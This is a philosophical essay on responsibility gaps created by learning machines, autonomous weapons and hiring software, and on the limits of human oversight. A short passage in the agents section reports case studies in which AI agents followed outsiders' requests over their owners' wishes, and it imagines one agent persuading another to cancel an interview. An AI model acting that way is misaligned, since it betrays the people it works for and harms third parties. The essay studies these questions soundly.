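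There may be no single person who understands the whole of a very large system. Several specialists could each understand a part of the interview software, talk to one another every day and run it well, without any of them understanding the whole. Under the condition as written, the software would not be under meaningful human control, despite the team's care. One could relax the condition to let a group hold the understanding jointly, but then the programmers and commanders might also claim to be such a group. The difference would have to be whether the members actually share what they know and accept responsibility together. A machine whose behaviour no person or team can foresee would still fail the relaxed condition.

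## The case that design cannot close responsibility gaps

Sceptics think that machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee are already common and that society will not give them up. Matthias built his argument on two premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently because of them.
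2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack this control.

If both are true, no human is responsible when such a machine goes wrong. Matthias adds that simpler programs with fixed rules cannot handle tasks like traffic control or medical diagnosis, so the gap will persist.

He takes his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza, as the theory of meaningful human control does. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a maker must be able to predict.

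The operating manual for an ordinary machine passes control from manufacturer to operator by stating what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. But no manual can list what a machine will do after it has learned something new.

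### Four machines

Matthias returns to the example of the vehicle lost on Mars, but now supposes that it can learn. The vehicle films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks difficult. If it drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and the code correct. The vehicle's route depended on what it learned after landing, which supports the second premise.

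The example of a lift system in a ninety-floor tower supports it more strongly. The system learns by trial and error, so it can keep idle lifts on the 34th floor during a conference there and stop when the conference ends. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Engineers may be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the best average waiting time. But it must sometimes make mistakes in order to learn, so even a more careful designer could not prevent these errors without taking away its ability to learn.

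The third machine is an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The makers did not program the gallop, and the parents who switched the robot on knew even less about it, so the case supports the premise for both makers and operators.

The last example is a program that identifies lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made it raise more false alarms. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat its purpose. The example shows that human supervision is sometimes unavailable, but it does not support the second premise, because the designers foresaw the false alarms and chose to accept them.

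Supporters of designed control concede much of this. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that AI can act too fast for people to intervene and that even its designers may not fully understand it.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is his notion of prediction. He admits that makers can make statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance, but dismisses these because they do not rule out errors. Yet a driver who speeds past a school cannot predict whether he will hit a child, or which one, and we still hold him responsible if he does.

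### Blame for the harm or for the risk

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a human choice. A commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a car company manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions. On this view, the tracing condition can be met even if nobody foresaw the particular accident.

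Matthias had noticed this possibility. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point".

In a hypothetical case, two employers buy the same interview software, knowing that about 5% of its rejections are wrong, and each uses it to reject twenty people. The first is lucky and makes no wrongful rejections, which has about a 36% chance of happening. The second makes two. If blame depends only on choice and knowledge, they deserve equal blame for taking the same risk. But many people would blame the second employer more, as they blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck and have not settled it.

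The reply fails completely when the risk was worth taking. If the cancer program saves many lives and no safer program exists, using it was not wrong, even though a healthy patient who gets a diagnosis of cancer suffers serious harm. There is then no wrong choice to blame anyone for. The clinic may still owe the patient an explanation and perhaps compensation.

It seems, then, that the choice to release a machine can justify blame for the harm itself only if the risk was unreasonable and the harm was of the kind that made it unreasonable. This covers more cases than Matthias allows. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists kinds of failure now well known in the industry, such as historical bias in training data and poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. An employer therefore cannot call a bias towards a regional accent unforeseeable just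 because nobody predicted that particular accent. For truly unforeseeable outcomes, the post recommends milder judgement but upholds a duty to put things right quickly.

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should be allocated primarily to people who had "prerequisite control" and expected to benefit personally. In hiring, this would probably be the employer. But even if this rule is fair, it does not show that the employer deserved blame. Whether that matters depends partly on how much weight one gives to resentment and similar reactions. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, identify this as an old dispute carried over into the debate about AI.

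### Three suspects for a war crime

In *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), Robert Sparrow bases his argument about autonomous weapons on the requirement that anyone who fights a war must make it possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths. He argues that an army that cannot meet this requirement treats its enemies like vermin and leaves grieving relatives with nobody to tell them why a person died. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

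Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each of them:

- The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, an autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. Unless the programmer was negligent, blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an officer does when firing artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the commander responsible for its choices.
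- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it could suffer as people do, an army would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, and would lose a main reason for sending it.

He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He does not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he thought still resembled artillery.

Sparrow's argument by elimination depends on showing that the commander is not responsible. A warning from the programmer does not help show that nobody is responsible, because it only passes responsibility to whoever uses the weapon anyway. The comparison with parents does not excuse the commander either. Parents stop being responsible because their children have become responsible for themselves, and Sparrow denies that the machine can become responsible for itself.

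Sparrow answers that some agents, such as child soldiers, are too independent for others to control but not mature enough to be responsible. This example seems to favour his opponents, since most people blame the officers who arm children, and blame them even more because the children cannot answer for what they do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's argument by elimination and looks for responsibility throughout the military chain of command, which includes many people besides the officer who gave the order.

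Part of Sparrow's argument still holds. A commander who releases a dangerous weapon may be guilty of recklessness, but a human pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be guilty of something worse. If nobody intended the bombing, nobody deserves that greater blame. The soldiers' relatives can learn who took the risk, but they may reasonably feel that blame for recklessness does not match what happened.

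Designers might require a person to approve every attack, but Sparrow thinks this would work only for a while. Combat keeps getting faster, an enemy can jam the link between weapon and operator, and once one country stops requiring approval, the others have a strong incentive to follow. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a program that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the program is wrong, the pilot controlled the shot but not the identification behind it. Employers face milder competitive pressure to drop human review, because companies that skip it can hire faster.

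### Many hands

Responsibility gaps can arise without competition or machine learning. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updates them for machine learning.

The problem of many hands arises at four levels. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions. Different groups write different parts of the software. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a model that another company has already trained, which many people helped to build. The problem also arises without machine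 learning. The Therac-25 had it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so did the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

Careful design of one component does not remove this barrier. Suppose the vendor of the interview software buys a speech recogniser from another company. The recogniser meets its maker's target for average errors. The vendor tests its own scoring program on accurate transcripts, and the program correctly rewards clear sentences. An applicant with an unusual accent speaks clearly, but the recogniser garbles some of her sentences and the scoring program marks her down for them. The harm came from the connection between the two components, which neither company tested. A better stop button on the scoring program would not have revealed the problem.

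The vendor could appoint someone to test the connections. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at every stage and regard tracing harm through reused models as a solvable technical challenge. But the person appointed can test only what suppliers disclose.

A mathematical result suggests that even full disclosure may not be enough to close a responsibility gap. Suppose three recruiters vote on whether a candidate is skilled and whether he is reliable. Anna thinks he is both, Ben thinks he is only skilled, and Carla thinks he is only reliable. One majority finds him skilled and another finds him reliable, so the panel hires him, although Ben and Carla would each have turned him down. If he performs badly, Ben and Carla can each point to a vote they cast against him.

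*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a 2018 proof by Braham and van Hees that such procedures can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" only if one person determines the group's decision. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome and nobody is responsible for all of it. A company can therefore either let one recruiter decide and lose the others' judgement, or accept that responsibility will sometimes be missing or fragmented. The result applies only to a particular kind of group decision, but it holds even when nobody is careless and no computer is involved.

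Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more hopeful about identifying the people who share responsibility. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also consider the company, which chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology firms. Their approach helps identify more people who should answer for the death, but it does not settle how much blame each deserves, or whether several small shares add up to the blame one reckless driver would bear.

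### Excuses, licences and error rates

The other three barriers are excuses and business practices that let people avoid answering for harm even when they could. Calling an error a "bug" suggests that nobody could have prevented it. This excuse gets weaker as tools improve, because an error that was once unavoidable becomes a sign of sloppy work. But machine learning has strengthened it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can treat each missed tumour as one of the expected errors.

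They can also blame the computer by saying that the program as a whole performs exactly as specified. Writing human control into a specification could invite the same excuse. If the specification requires recruiters to catch nine in ten planted errors, the employer may come to regard missing the tenth as a property of the system, although people chose the figure and could have chosen a stricter one.

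Designers have the least influence over ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do, and some refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Even if an employer designs an excellent review process, its contract with the vendor may prevent recruiters from asking the questions they need to ask.

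Cooper and colleagues do not regard the barriers as permanent. Many computer scientists came to treat discrimination caused by biased data as a fault they had a duty to correct, though they could have accepted it as unavoidable. That change came from professional expectations as much as from better algorithms.

### What design can reach

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, including a "culpability gap" in blame and an "active responsibility gap" in forward-looking responsibility. The gaps have different causes, so a measure that closes one may not affect another.

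| Gap | Main causes | What design could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Many contributors and unpredictable, opaque systems give people real excuses | Give a named person knowledge of the system's limits and the power to stop it | Harm from reasonable risks or from many small faults |
| Moral accountability | Users cannot explain the system, or have no occasion or incentive to | Provide usable explanations and time to discuss them | Models that nobody can explain, and people unwilling to talk |
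| Public accountability | Decisions move from officials to programmers and private contractors | Record who turned which rule into code, and require contractors to disclose it | Regulators or parliaments that do not ask or act |
| Forward-looking responsibility | People do not know their duties, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil them | Assign duties and train people for them | Managers who reward speed and staff who do not care |

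A doctor who uses a diagnostic program may know that it is accurate but be unable to tell a patient why it reached its diagnosis. A better explanation could help with this gap in moral accountability. In some American states, private contractors could not or would not explain why their welfare software failed. An explanation of the algorithm would help little there if the contractor kept that explanation secret.

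Better explanations cannot close all four gaps, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the hope that they could as "technical solutionism". An expert may understand an accident afterwards even if nobody could have understood the system in time to prevent it. Explanations are also not always necessary, since a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable has enough information to decide not to use it.

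They have a similar objection to "legal solutionism". A fund can compensate victims without finding fault, but it doesn't make engineers more careful, and rich companies can treat the payments as a cost of business. Liability also tends to miss people who take bad risks but happen to harm nobody.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists". Both concentrate on blame for autonomous machines, although bureaucracies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. "Deflationists", at the other extreme, think old standards of care are adequate for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care in building AI is, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

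Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design whole organisations for meaningful human control, but they present this as a sketch and leave open how well it would close the gaps. The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt that it would close them fully. Design can give people duties and the means to fulfil them, but it cannot guarantee that they will want to.

### Agents without a clear owner

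Recent versions of the sceptical argument concern AI agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent, so it may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. That conclusion does not follow from incomplete control alone, because nobody has complete control over a car either, and drivers can still be responsible for crashes. Responsibility requires enough control, and a user may have enough when she decides to give an agent access to a bank account.

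The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) pose a harder problem. People tend to hold an agent's owner responsible for it, but the agents studied did not reliably act as if they answered to their owners. They also tried to satisfy other people's requests and social cues. When agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. Suppose an applicant's agent persuades the employer's agent to cancel a rival's interview. Neither owner asked for this, and the company behind each agent may have tested it only with people. The decision to release each agent can still be traced, but each owner accepted only part of the risk.

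*Agents of Chaos* warns that the gap will widen unless developers build the foundations of responsibility into agents from the start, which leaves a role for design. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end, but that investigators can still locate the source of a behaviour if they can establish in enough detail what each agent had promised to do. For the two hiring agents, that would mean recording what each was authorised to do, and in which version, when they exchanged messages.

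Such records do not help if nobody can find the agent's owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests ways of holding the AI itself accountable in such cases. The designers are right that a human chose to release the agent, but a victim cannot demand an answer from someone nobody can identify. Developers could require an owner's verified name before an agent can send messages or spend money, although this would only work for agents whose makers chose to include the check.

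## The case that gaps are absent, tolerable or can be filled by choice

Many philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow are mistaken about responsibility gaps or exaggerate the danger. If these critics are right, designers who work to prevent gaps may be misdirecting their effort.

### Ordinary demands for an answer

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that AI has not created a responsibility gap. It disagrees with both the pessimists who would scale back or halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that one exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument as two cases. If investigators can trace a harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, then it would not be right to blame anyone,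 so the demand for a culprit is a mistake and there is still no gap.

The argument is weakest in the second case. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a gap requires responsibility to be both absent and needed, which is why nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets. But an employer chose to let software judge applicants, so an applicant can reasonably expect someone to answer for the result. Her expectation can still be reasonable if no suitable person exists, just as customers of a bankrupt shop can reasonably ask for their money back.

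Tigard is more persuasive about how people respond to harm. His *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes someone who suffers from a friend's carelessness, gets upset, and shows it in the hope of an apology and better behaviour. Such responses depend on roles and relationships, and they help people locate responsibility. Similarly, a rejected applicant can write to the employer and ask for reasons without first proving who controlled the scores. This is a good argument for giving her someone to write to, but that person may not know why the software rejected her.

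She could also blame the company itself. In 2007 the philosopher David Copp considered cases in which every member of an organisation has an excuse or justification, yet it seems implausible that nobody is to blame. He concluded that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, object that he infers this agency from our wish to blame something. A company that can respond only to its own interests, and never to moral reasons, is exempt from blame, as a small child is, however much we want to blame it. Copp's argument therefore needs separate evidence that the employer can respond to moral reasons, which a working complaints procedure might provide.

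*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, also argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap.

### Commanders and supervisors

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that those who see a responsibility gap in war wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he draws on Nozick's idea of tracking, but he applies it to the commander's orders, comparing what would happen across similar situations if she gave the order and if she did not. The weapon may kill someone if she sends it out, but it will kill nobody if she keeps it in its hangar. She cannot choose the victim, but this does not excuse her, any more than it would excuse a killer who let chance decide which of two people died and had hoped it would be the other one.

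Himmelreich sets aside the question of what the commander knew, so at most he shows that she meets one of the usual conditions of responsibility. He also limits his claim to cases where deploying the weapon risks harm and withholding it does not. Few employers have such a choice. The company bought its interview software partly because people discriminate too, and a recruiter might have turned down the same applicant. To show that the company controlled the outcome, one would have to compare the software with a better alternative the company could have chosen.

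*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) begins with two car crashes. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted it bore some responsibility. After a fatal Tesla crash that May, Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Both companies promised to improve their cars.

Nyholm thinks we can settle such cases better if we ask what kind of agent the car is. A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket is a basic agent. More advanced agents pursue their goals within rules, and some are supervised by an authority who can stop them or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm places automated cars in the supervised category. He concludes that they act together with people, who are in charge, and that we should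 look for responsibility among those people.

*Instrumental Robots* (2020) reconstructs this argument step by step. The weakest step is Nyholm's move from the claim that a machine acts under supervision to the claim that machine and supervisor act together. A guard supervises a prisoner and can stop him, but the two are not acting together. Nyholm could give up the idea of collaboration and still hold the supervisor responsible for supervising badly, though only as far as the supervisor can actually watch and intervene.

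de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, accepts that cars do not act independently of people but doubts that this tells us who is responsible. Nyholm proposes a set of questions for finding the people most responsible for what a car does. In the hiring case, each one could lead to someone different:

| Nyholm's question, adapted to hiring | A possible answer |
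|---|---|
| Who supervises the system? | The recruiter |
| Who can start or stop it? | The head of recruitment |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The managers who wrote the old evaluations |
| Who is best placed to monitor it? | The vendor, which sees results from many customers |
| Who understands how it works? | The vendor's data scientist |

De Jong gives the example of a car that crashes on the way to a grocery store. The driver chose the store and the company's software chose the route, but the driver and the company have different aims and no common chain of command, so it is unclear who was in charge of the trip. The objection is weaker if one treats Nyholm's questions as advice to designers. An employer can arrange its hiring so that the person who supervises the software can also stop it and has access to someone who understands it.

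### Missing control instead of missing responsibility

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
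3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. So there are no cases in which blame is fitting but impossible.

The second step resembles the familiar principle that we can only be obliged to do what we can do. Even if one accepts it, the argument rules out only gaps that fit its definition. Da Silva defines a gap differently, as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories attribute to people and the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. Such a mismatch involves no contradiction, since the amount suggested by intuition can exceed the amount any theory attributes. To rule out this kind of gap, one has to show that the intuitions are wrong.

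Veluwenkamp and Hindriks try to explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. People forget that a bad outcome may be nobody's fault, and they overlook those who are indirectly to blame. Suppose a worker at an industrial plant is injured because safety officers and managers failed to put in the required protections. The staff who ran the machinery have an excuse, but the officers and managers, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call "enablers", do not. The designers and manufacturers of a self-driving car are enablers too. A company that deliberately arranges for a machine to do its dirty work is still to blame for that arrangement.

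A third explanation is that we compare Sparrow's aircraft with a human pilot, which makes blame for recklessness seem too little. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the anthropomorphic mistake. If the machine is not a moral agent, it is more like a small child than a pilot, and we do not think blame is missing when a small child does something terrible. This weakens Sparrow's case, but it may not comfort the soldiers' relatives, who can grieve that there is no one to blame without believing that the aircraft is like a pilot.

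Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want designers to worry about "control gaps". An agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. A drunk driver has one as soon as he gets into the car, even if he gets home without hitting anyone, because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A careful driver who has an accident because the sun blinds her does not have a control gap. Since a machine cannot close its own gap, its enablers have a duty to do so. They are directly to blame if they neglect this duty and indirectly to blame for any resulting accident.

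This changes the designer's job in two ways. The designer can find a control gap by testing, before anyone suffers harm, whereas in the usual sense a gap in blame appears only afterwards. The designer also has more options than adding human control:

- make the artificial agent a real moral agent, which is more realistic for organisations than for machines
- give people meaningful control over it, so that they and the machine together respond to moral reasons
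- add safety barriers that prevent harm or limit it
- restrict where and how anyone may use it, as when drones must keep away from built-up areas.

The last two options reduce how much control the system needs. A barrier might let the interview software invite applicants but never reject them. A restriction might limit it to jobs for which independent testers have checked it for bias.

In *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023), Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose making users responsible before they let a machine act. They have also objected that the control-gap view would approve any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some flaws in people as part of being human, and a machine need not have those flaws.

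An average error rate would be a poor standard for what is tolerable, because it doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rejections are wrong, and all 50 fall on the 100 rejected applicants who come from another region. The average error rate is 5%, but half of that group's rejections are unjust. A designer who wants to close the control gap has to consider both the size of the risk and who bears it.

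The account also contains a circle. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain acceptable risk partly through blame, so that if an accident is blameless, the risk was acceptable. A designer therefore can't ignore blame entirely, because judgements about blame help set the limit on risk. The shift of attention is still useful, and Baum and colleagues now describe their task as closing a control gap.

### What is bad about a gap?

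In 2022, Peter Königs considered two main worries about responsibility gaps, that they have bad consequences and that they break the rules of just war, and thought that neither justified much alarm even if the gaps exist. Only the first worry could apply to hiring. If nobody is to blame for unjust rejections, companies may take less care to avoid them. But a regulator can make companies take care through measures such as inspections and compensation, without deciding that anyone deserves blame.

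In 2016 Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people harmed by a robot will want to punish someone, but nobody may deserve it. By 2022 he thought that gaps are sometimes welcome, because people face tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and any decision sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong or fail somebody, and may carry the memory for years. If she passes the decision to a colleague, the colleague bears that burden instead. Danaher argues that delegating such a choice to a machine reduces this burden, because the machine does not suffer from having made the choice. We get this benefit only if we accept that nobody bears full responsibility for the result.

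The argument has force where the choice is tragic and both options are defensible. Even then, somebody had to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first, so part of the burden has only moved to whoever wrote the rule. The interview software's mistake was not tragic, because inviting the qualified applicant it rejected for her accent would have sacrificed nothing of value. An employer could easily call ordinary decisions tragic to justify handing them to a machine, so it would need to show why each choice was impossible to get right.

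Both arguments mainly concern the people who might bear responsibility. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* asks instead how victims can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to feelings such as resentment. *Find the Gap* (2024) describes a "vulnerability gap", which arises because machines cannot feel the force of a complaint and the people who work with machines are often in positions where complaints never reach them. For example, a recruiter does not face applicants' anger if he never meets them and his company sends rejections from an address nobody reads. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2020) gives a reason to change this, which is that on a relational view people owe an explanation to those whom a decision affects.

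Königs could accept most of this. An applicant can get an explanation, an apology and a second chance without anybody being guilty. In a gap of this kind she loses a culprit, and we can fairly ask how much she needs one. But the reply on behalf of victims refutes the idea that we can leave a gap alone, because someone has to provide the explanation and the second chance, and that person needs a reason to regard it as their job.

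### Answering without fault

Kiener offers such a reason. He thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, provided that responsibility means answerability. On his account, a person is strictly answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. They caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. They had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

"Strictly" means that fault is not required. Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. He is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask him to account for it, and he owes them a reply even if they already know that he drove carefully. He need only say that he did his best and could not prevent it.

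Kiener explains this duty with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we have a reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Someone who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver met his duty to be careful, but he failed to keep people safe, which was the purpose of that care. The next best thing is to answer to the parents. If he refuses, he adds disrespect to the harm he has already done.

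Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive. A critic could explain the driver's duty as ordinary decency, which a passer-by who saw the accident would also owe the parents. Kiener answers that an eyewitness gives a detached report, whereas the driver has to explain his own conduct and assure the parents that he cares about the rights of others. The two do seem to differ, but it is less clear that the difference makes the driver responsible in a new sense.

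David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, thinks it does not. In his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity when the child ran out. Baum and colleagues take up Kiener's reply, which distinguishes the opportunity at the moment of the accident from the earlier opportunity to take precautions. The driver had that earlier opportunity whenever he checked his brakes. Shoemaker could still say that the driver used it perfectly, and ask what the driver has left to answer for. The two sides may agree on what the driver should do and disagree only on whether to call it responsibility.

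Kiener lists discrimination by a hiring algorithm among the harms that everyone who develops or uses such a system must guard against. The data scientist, the vendor's managers, the head of recruitment and the recruiter could therefore all be answerable for one unjust rejection. None of them can reduce their own share by pointing to the others, because answerability is not divided among the people who bear it. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software makes a car speed up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car would not have crashed without both faults, and each person is answerable for the whole crash. Someone who had designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation would not be answerable, because the backup did not contribute to the crash.

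This does not answer every version of the worry. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) observes that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who could deserve punishment, and Kiener with who must explain and justify. Both Sparrow and Kiener could be right about the same rejection. Kiener replies that once we have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it is unclear why we would need more, although blame remains possible if the answers reveal a fault. That seems right for an honest accident but harder to accept in Sparrow's example.

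### Is taking responsibility more than a promise to pay?

When many people are responsible for a piece of software, an applicant cannot realistically question them all, but if she or a regulator picks out one, that person can complain that the choice is arbitrary. Kiener proposes that someone volunteer. He and the philosopher David Enoch had already argued, separately, that people can sometimes make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener can now answer that some responsibility was there all along. The volunteer gives others permission to hold them answerable first, so nobody has singled them out unfairly.

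Companies have made such declarations. According to the headline of a 2015 news report that De Jong cites, Volvo, Google and Mercedes would accept responsibility for collisions of their self-driving cars. A cynic will say that they were only promising to pay for repairs.

Compensation, however, can be separated from explanation. An insurer can pay an employer's debts in full, for example, but it cannot give the employer's reasons for using a piece of software. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that all users of automated cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all impose the same risk and whose car hits someone is a matter of luck. Victims would be compensated, but no particular user would owe them an explanation. Baum and colleagues ensure that someone does owe an explanation, and they treat compensation as a separate question.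 They add that people keep their right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how the machine reached its decision.

An employer that takes responsibility for every rejection promises more than money if applicants can question it and what they say can lead it to reopen a case or change the software. If it sends each complainant a cheque and a standard apology without opening the file, it has only promised to pay. The comparison between Google and Tesla supports this reading. Both companies promised technical improvements, so what Google's admission added was a party that had agreed to answer for the crash.

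A declaration cannot make anyone guilty of a fault they did not commit, or turn the software's judgement into the speaker's own. *Owning Decisions* (2024) separates answerability from attributability, which rests on the idea that actions express something about the person who acts. A manager who agrees to answer for a list she never assessed can explain why she trusted the software, but she has no reasons of her own for rejecting any particular applicant.

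The declaration must also be made freely. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, also consider taking responsibility for what one did not control. This can be admirable in a person with power. But if a company makes a junior recruiter "take responsibility" for the software as a condition of her job, it has built a moral crumple zone, even if she signs an agreement. The party that volunteers should be one that can change the system, which in hiring usually means the employer or the vendor. Kiener's rejection of the pie model also helps here, because the others remain answerable after one party takes responsibility.

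### One wrongful rejection

These views lead to different advice about the applicant whom the software rejected because of her accent.

| View | What a designer should do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary practices already reach the case (Tigard) | Give her someone to write to, with the power to investigate |
| Whoever deploys the system has control (Himmelreich) | Have a named manager decide whether to use the software, and compare it with real alternatives |
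| People act as supervisors (Nyholm) | Put supervision, knowledge and the power to stop the software in the same hands |
| The problem is missing control (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) | Find out how likely the error is to recur and for whom, then change or restrict the software |
| A gap does little harm (Königs) | Correct the error and prevent others, without insisting on a culprit |
| A gap can spare people a burden (Danaher) | Nothing special here, because the choice was not tragic |
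| Someone can take responsibility (Kiener) | Agree in advance who answers first, and keep the records needed for a real reply |

An employer could follow most of this advice at once. The main conflict is over whether a recruiter should review the software's list. Suppose tests show that the software, once it no longer scores voices, makes fewer unjust rejections on its own than when a hurried recruiter reviews its list. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then have no objection in principle to dropping the review, but doing so would remove the most obvious supervisor on Nyholm's account. Kiener's account would still work, because a company can answer for a rejection that no human reviewed, as long as somebody there can reopen the case.

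The designer should therefore write two separate requirements, one that limits unjust rejections and one that gives every rejected applicant somebody who must answer her. Human review before each decision is one way to meet the first requirement, if the reviewers catch enough errors.

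## Whether people exercise the control a design gives them

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch, which matters to both sides of the dispute over designed control. Supporters want someone in the system to have the information and power to step in. Critics reply that having a power nobody could realistically have used doesn't make a person responsible. A recruiter with an override button, 72 seconds per case and two hundred cases left has formal control, but an applicant who blames her for missing one bad score may be blaming her for an ordinary human limitation.

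Detection rates therefore matter for responsibility as well as safety. If most competent, willing people miss a certain kind of error under certain working conditions, whoever set those conditions is more responsible than the person who missed it. Someone who misses an error that most people catch under the same conditions has a weaker excuse.

### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill to do so, and they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something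 has already gone wrong.

People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Rare faults are also harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

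A more reliable machine can make people worse at checking it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes that keeping overseers alert costs more as the AI makes fewer errors, and that a rational manager might prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

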